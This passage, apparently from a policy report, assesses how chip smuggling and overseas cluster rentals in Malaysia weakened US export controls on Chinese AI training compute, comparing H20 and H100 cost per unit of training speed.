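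Smuggling and overseas rentals weakened the controls considerably, especially for companies that could rent large clusters in Malaysia. Rented and smuggled chips make up just over half of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute, and Moonshot's fear of losing its overseas access suggests that such chips supported important training runs. A third group says these leaks made the controls largely ineffective before 2026, but that goes too far for training inside China, where matching one US run would have taken almost a year's output of H20s. One analyst told The Cipher Brief that the controls still impose "a large differential cost" despite the smuggling. The H20's price per unit of training speed, nearly three times the H100's, supports that view.
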